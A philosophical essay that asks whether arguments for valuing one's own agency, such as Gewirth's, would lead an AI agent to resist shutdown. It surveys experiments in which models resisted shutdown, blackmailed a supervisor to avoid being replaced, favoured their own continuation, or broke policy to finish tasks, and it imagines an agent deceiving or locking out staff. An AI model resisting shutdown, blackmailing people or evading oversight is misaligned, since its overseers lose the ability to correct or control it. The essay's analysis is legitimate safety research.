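The assumption is also too weak to support the conclusion about agency. We can understand the woman with the umbrella without assuming that she accepts Gewirth's argument or values her own humanity. People understood one another for thousands of years before anyone had thought of either idea.

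An interpreter can also always make the agent's behavior count as rational by changing the goal they attribute to it. If the archive agent lets the staff switch it off, we can say that it only wanted someone to translate the letters, and if it resists, we can say that it wanted to translate them itself.

Bales makes a similar point about expected utility. We can represent any behaviour as maximizing expected utility if we choose the agent's probabilities and values to fit. So learning that the archive agent will act as if it maximized expected utility gives us no information about what it will do on Friday. We also need to know what it values.

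We can forecast what an agent will do by first establishing its goal. Suppose that for three weeks the agent has turned down faster software because the software would have done some of the translating. This suggests that it wants to do the work itself, so we can predict that it will object on Friday. Dennett recommends treating a system as rational for this kind of purpose because doing so often predicts what the system does. We find out how well this works for a given AI system by trying it.

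Even a perfect record of means-rationality might be weak evidence of how an agent would behave when tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Raz's remark that opportunities to be incoherent about means may be very rare, so the archive agent might go years without facing one.

### A calculation with invented numbers

We can illustrate how much a sound argument could matter by assigning invented probabilities to the linking premises. For now, we assume that the motive, if the agent has it, favours staying on.

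Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the archive agent is an agent in the sense the argument requires. If it is, there is a 0.6 chance that it accepts the conclusion. If it accepts the conclusion, there is a 0.5 chance that doing so motivates it, and if it is motivated, there is a 0.4 chance that this motive outweighs its other motives. The chance that all four are true is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.06.

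The agent might also try to stay on for other reasons, such as wanting to finish the letters. If the chance of that is 20% whenever the argument doesn't lead it to resist, the forecast is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.20, or 24.8%.

Suppose the argument is unsound but still fairly convincing, so the agent's chance of accepting it is 0.4 instead of 0.6. The chance that it leads the agent to resist is then 0.04, and the forecast is 23.2%.

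| | Chance of acceptance | Chance that the argument leads to resistance | Forecast of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never meets the argument | 0 | 0 | 20.0% |
| The argument is unsound | 0.4 | 0.04 | 23.2% |
| The argument is sound | 0.6 | 0.06 | 24.8% |

The argument raises the forecast by 4.8 points if it is sound. If it is unsound, it still raises the forecast by 3.2 points, two thirds as much, because the agent might believe it anyway. If we thought the argument had an even chance of being sound, our forecast would be 24.0%, and a proof of its soundness would raise that by only 0.8 points.

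The calculation leaves out some of the effect of persuasion, because a system that isn't an agent in Gewirth's sense could read his book, wrongly conclude that it is one, and act on that belief.

The best reply is that a very capable agent should be better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Suppose it would accept the argument with probability 0.9 if it were sound and only 0.05 if it weren't. The forecast is then 27.2% if the argument is sound and 20.4% if it isn't, a difference of 6.8 points. This is a real difference, but the other premises limit it. Even if the agent were certain to accept a sound argument, the forecast would be only 28%.

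### When the link would be strong

The link would be much stronger if developers had trained the archive agent to act on its own conclusions about what it ought to do, and to put them ahead of its instructions. Whether Gewirth was right would then make a large difference to the forecast. If all four chances were 0.9, the forecast would be about 72%. If the argument were unsound and the agent had only a 0.4 chance of accepting it, the forecast would be about 43%.

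Before Friday, the librarians could look for signs that arguments change the agent's behaviour. For example, they could try to convince it that translators ought to mark every doubtful word, then see whether it starts marking them even though its instructions call for clean copy. If it regularly changed its behaviour in this way, it would be more likely to act on an argument about its own agency. If it agreed but carried on as before, the librarians would have less reason to worry about the arguments it had been reading.

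But an agent that reliably acts on Gewirth's conclusions would act on all of them, including the PGC's duties to others. Suppose the library wants to switch the agent off because the agent's server is overheating and could start a fire in the reading room. The library will keep its files and restart it on a new machine in the spring. The PGC would require the agent to accept the shutdown, because the readers' lives are at risk and the agent would lose only some time.

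In that case, the more likely the agent is to act on the argument, the less likely it is to resist. With the original numbers, the predicted chance of resistance falls from 20% to 18.8%. With all four probabilities set to 0.9, it falls to about 7%.

Most cases are less clear than a fire. If the library just wants newer software, a Gewirthian might allow the agent to protect itself. But to do so, the agent would usually have to deceive the staff or lock them out, which interferes with their freedom as Gewirth defines it. With the original numbers, the argument would make resistance more likely overall only if more than one in five of the agents that acted on it resisted.

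## What tests of current models show about self-preservation

Suppose the archive agent locks the librarians out on Friday to avoid being switched off. It may be doing this only to finish the letters, as instrumental convergence would predict. We would expect an agent with this motive to stop resisting once it has finished, or if its goal includes stopping when the librarians ask.

The model may instead value its own agency in a way that gives it a motive to stay on. If so, we would expect it to resist shutdown whatever its task, both before and after the task is done, and even when its instructions clearly give shutdown priority.

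Two other explanations require neither motive. The agent may be imitating stories in its training text in which machines fight for their lives, in which case it should resist more when its situation resembles one of those stories. Alternatively, training may have left it with a habit of arguing against replacement, and that habit should vary from model to model and change with further training. These explanations can overlap, since an agent could pick up a concern for its own agency from stories.

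A purely normative claim makes no prediction about Friday, so nothing the agent does then counts for or against it.

### Interrupting a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. By Thorstad's account, they gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

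When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate at which they resisted fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a follow-up to an earlier version of this test. Under their stricter standard, a model complied only if it immediately asked for the next problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 7% of 1,000 runs. Warning it in advance that it must allow a shutdown raised this to 84%, and making clear that shutdown took priority over everything else raised it to 100%. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

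In their most informative experiment, the researchers returned to the original, unclear instructions but moved the shutdown to after the models had submitted their answers. All three models complied in every run. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after the test as during it, so the result is evidence against a strong motive of that kind, though the researchers allow that a mild one could remain. Gemini's output also often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

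Thorstad says the resistance ended because the models were told a more capable model would replace them. But they were already complying fully under the clearer instructions when the researchers told them they would be wiped and replaced, so the experiment shows only that the news didn't make them start resisting again. It doesn't show whether the prospect of a good successor would make a resisting agent stop.

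The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. A reader objected that a model is following the logic of instrumental convergence if it sees that staying on would help with its task and gives up the idea only because someone has forbidden it. One of the researchers replied that this was a narrow kind of convergence, tied to one assigned task, and that the results showed no sign of a general tendency to self-preservation. The reader answered that convergence had only ever meant this kind of reasoning, repeated across many tasks.

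The reader seems right about what Bostrom and Omohundro predicted. But the researcher's reply works against anyone who cites the maths test as evidence that models value their own agency, because a goal of finishing the problems is enough to explain the results.

Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene substantially. But he thinks this is weak evidence that they would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. The maths test involved a single task and no significant harm, and clearer instructions largely solved the problem in every model but Grok 4.

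The point about harm is the strongest of these. A model that ignores a shutdown notice to finish a quiz might well stop if people would otherwise die. The claim that the problem lies largely with one model is less convincing, because it is true only of the runs with an explicit instruction to comply. Without that instruction, which users may not think to give, the three most capable models nearly always resisted.

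### Blackmail

The best-known result comes from a 2025 test in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models access to fictional company emails. Claude 4 could work out from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Models from other companies also resorted to blackmail.

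Some models resorted to blackmail even when the emails threatened them with replacement that didn't conflict with any goal they had, so wanting to finish a task can't fully explain the behavior. But the test doesn't distinguish concern for one's own agency from imitation. A model trained to continue text has probably learned that when a character in a thriller is about to be destroyed and discovers a secret about the person responsible, the character tends to use it as blackmail.

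Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to protect *other* models from shutdown. A model doesn't normally secure its own agency by protecting another's. The models may have been following patterns in human writing, where people often protect loved ones and even strangers. The researchers also suggest that the models may be generally averse to harming other agents.

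Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. The company's training included cases in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. So developers could train models not to blackmail in this scenario, whatever had caused them to do it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) still describes related failures in newer models, such as sabotaging code and assisting fraud, though neither is obviously a way to stay in operation.

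### Judging one's own replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 undramatic scenarios. In each, someone has to decide whether to replace an AI system with a new one that scores up to five percentage points better on average. Each model answered every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement.

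Suppose a model playing the archive agent says a two-point improvement isn't worth the trouble of switching, but when playing the new system, it says the same two points clearly justify the switch. Migliarini and colleagues count this as one case of self-preservation bias. Thirteen of the 23 models showed it in more than 40% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason before answering.

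The models had no unfinished task in these scenarios, so the test rules out task completion as an explanation much better than the maths problems did. But the models might have been arguing for whichever side they had, as a barrister does, without trying to preserve anything.

To check this, the researchers also asked each model to judge the scenarios as an outsider. In the most biased models, the verdicts given as an outsider matched those given as the proposed replacement much better than those given as the system in use. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from resisting replacement, which is some evidence against the barrister explanation. This evidence is weaker where the two systems scored almost the same, because the one model whose results the researchers plot in detail mostly favored the existing system in those cases even as an outsider.

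Adding a sentence to the instructions often changed the rate. These are the results for two versions of the same Qwen model:

| Added to the instructions | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will be asked too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's utility above your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
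| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Migliarini and colleagues think the third row shows that models resist a break in their identity. The result would also fit Bostrom's view that an agent may care more about the continuity of its goals than about any particular running copy. A simpler explanation is that a fine-tuned version of the existing system is usually a less risky upgrade, so even a librarian with no stake in the matter might be readier to accept it.

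The last row is harder to reconcile with the view that only the task matters. Even when directly instructed to accept replacement, the version without reasoning showed the bias in nearly a third of scenarios. We would expect this persistence if the model were concerned for its own agency, but also if the bias were a trained habit. Reasoning greatly reduced the bias, perhaps because it helped the model notice the inconsistency or the test.

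A low self-preservation score doesn't always reflect good judgement. When the researchers used real models' names and published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let almost any rival replace it, including some with worse results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. This looks more like brand loyalty than a wish to survive, since either replacement would have ended Gemini 2.5 Pro's deployment.

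### Shutdown during ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually forbade. In one task, the agent had to submit some analyses before its machine shut down, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown. Other shortcuts, such as taking money from another team's budget, had nothing to do with survival.

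Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. When models couldn't finish the task by the official route, the number rose from 4 to 37 out of 210 runs. If policy permitted the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help with the task than when it did.

These comparisons separate task completion from the other explanations better than any earlier test. Models mostly broke the rules when this was the only way to finish the task. Neither describing the task as critical nor adding existential language made a difference. If the models had been imitating stories about desperate machines, we might have expected the more dramatic wording to matter.

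Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that motives can't be read directly from the results. The 5.1% figure isn't a rate of self-preservation, because it combines survival with other shortcuts. But the results fit an agent whose goal is to finish its work much better than one whose goal is to keep running whatever happens.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a larger scale. (Elliott Thornley, whose theorem about the shutdown button came up earlier, is a co-author.) They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents at work and observed how a model responded. Two of the three sets of recordings came from standard programming tests and the third from real developers' conversations. They ran 63,000 tests, covering every combination of seven models, 150 recordings, six kinds of request and ten positions for the request. The models could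 check a digital signature to find out whether a request was genuine.

Models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of programming tests, 3.6% in the other and 1.4% in the developers' conversations. The small open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7%. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

In all three settings, models complied most often when told that the task had been cancelled. In the developers' conversations, they failed to comply with 0.3% of these requests, compared with 2.7% of plain requests to stop. We should expect this if the models mainly aimed to finish the task, since cancellation leaves nothing to finish. Cancellation would give them no reason to stop if they aimed to stay in operation.

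Models that explained why they hadn't stopped often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but requested a delay because it hadn't submitted its work. Such explanations aren't always accurate, and models gave none for about half of their refusals in one set of programming tests.

Fable 5 probably refused some requests to guard against forged messages, not because of the task or its own survival. In one set of programming tests, it failed to comply with 23% of requests before Biyani and colleagues added the signature check, and complied with all of them afterward. It also ignored 31 of 32 fake requests hidden in files, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of them. An archive agent that ignores an unsigned note telling it to stop may just be doing what a sensible employee would do.

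This study covers many more tasks than the maths test, which partly answers Thorstad's complaint about relying on one, and it shows that capable models can have very low rates of resistance. But the user supplied every goal, and Biyani and colleagues point out that a model might resist more if it were pursuing a goal it had acquired in training. They also tested only how models respond to a request, not whether they would try to stop anyone from making one.

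### What training can add

Developers can accidentally change how a model responds to shutdown. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for small sets of training examples that looked ordinary but changed a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. They found 6,575 sets that each produced one of eight target behaviours, including arguing against shutdown.

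Machine learning researchers then tried to predict the effects of 64 of these sets. They predicted an effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Only eight of the 64 sets were chosen because they produced resistance to shutdown, but about two thirds of the 64 increased it.

The models could produce these results without having acquired a wish to survive. Ye and colleagues suspect that training on their examples makes a model more willing to accept the premise of questions about shutdown. A small model that used to reply that it is only a program might now answer as though shutdown would harm it. The researchers also tested only single written replies, so we don't know whether the same models would act to avoid a shutdown. Still, a few hundred ordinary training examples about something else might lead an agent to plead against being shut down.

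*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a stranger way that training could make an agent resist shutdown. Suppose the library wants the agent to shut down and rewards it for each step towards doing so, such as packing away a file. If the agent comes to value these steps for their own sake, it may keep finding more files to pack and never shut down. It would resist even with no task left to finish, and still not because it valued its agency.

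Models can also learn to say that they mind being shut down while behaving much as before. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) discusses an experiment that trained models on text containing claims to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown and a desire for autonomy, neither of which appeared in the training text, but they remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. An archive agent might sincerely report that it would rather keep running and still stop when the librarians ask.

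In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) come closest to testing what happens when a model has reasons to value its own operation. They trained a small Qwen model on three versions of replies that argued against shutdown. One gave explicit first-person reasons why continuing mattered, such as the knowledge the model had built up and the work it would leave unfinished. Another left out the personal stake but still recommended keeping the system on for practical reasons.

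The version with the most explicit personal reasons produced the strongest self-preservation in 36 new scenarios. In one, the model ran a university help desk that was moving to new accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it stay available during the move.

This shows that training a model to give reasons for its survival can make it argue for its survival in new situations. But the researchers trained the model to write those reasons, so it didn't change its behaviour because it had come across an argument and judged it to be sound. The reasons were also mostly about being useful, and an agent could accept them without thinking that its agency mattered in itself.

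In another experiment in the same paper, De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to put the answers to maths problems in a box and tested whether it would also box its answers to other questions. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its other answers. When each example began with a sentence saying that the model always boxed its answers, the figure was 94.5%. When the sentence said only that the question was one of a larger set of problems, the figure was still 62.5%. They can't explain this. If an irrelevant sentence can have such a large effect, a change in behaviour after training on a philosophical argument might have little to do with the argument.

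They also describe earlier work that trained a larger Qwen model to answer from a philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour in fictional scenarios, including copying itself out of its owner's control. In their own experiments with such training, misbehaviour stayed low when they mixed in ordinary examples from the start, but later training on ordinary examples could bring it back. So a philosophical outlook can affect a model's behaviour, at least when developers train it in, but the effect may not last.

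### The missing test

No published experiment seems to have given a model an argument like Gewirth's or Korsgaard's and then observed what it did when faced with shutdown. Such an experiment would test the linking premises directly, because it could measure separately whether the model accepts the conclusion and whether it acts on it.

The argument could come up during ordinary work. Suppose a philosopher argues in one of the archive's letters that every agent must value its own agency. The archive agent translates the letter on Monday. On Tuesday, the researchers ask a copy of the agent whether the argument is sound, in a separate conversation that starts from the same record of its work. The original keeps translating, and on Friday it receives a genuine shutdown request.

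On Monday, other copies of the agent would each translate one of four other letters. One would contain an equally persuasive argument with a hidden mistake, and another would argue that an agent can value its agency and still let others switch it off. A third would tell the story of a machine that fights for its life, and a fourth would be about the price of coal. If the story increased resistance as much as the philosopher's argument did, imitation would be the most likely explanation. If the flawed argument increased resistance just as much, the effect would depend on the argument's persuasiveness rather than its soundness.

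The researchers would also need to vary Friday's shutdown requests. Some should come when half the letters are still untranslated, and others after the agent has finished, when only a motive beyond the task would make it resist. Some should concern a different system, the map agent. An agent that has come to value its own agency should object more to its own shutdown than to the map agent's. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, already uses this comparison in written scenarios for a very small model.

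The experiment would have to be large, because the best models rarely resist. If 0.3% of agents resisted after reading about coal and 1% resisted after reading the philosopher's letter, the researchers would need about 2,000 independent runs with each letter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
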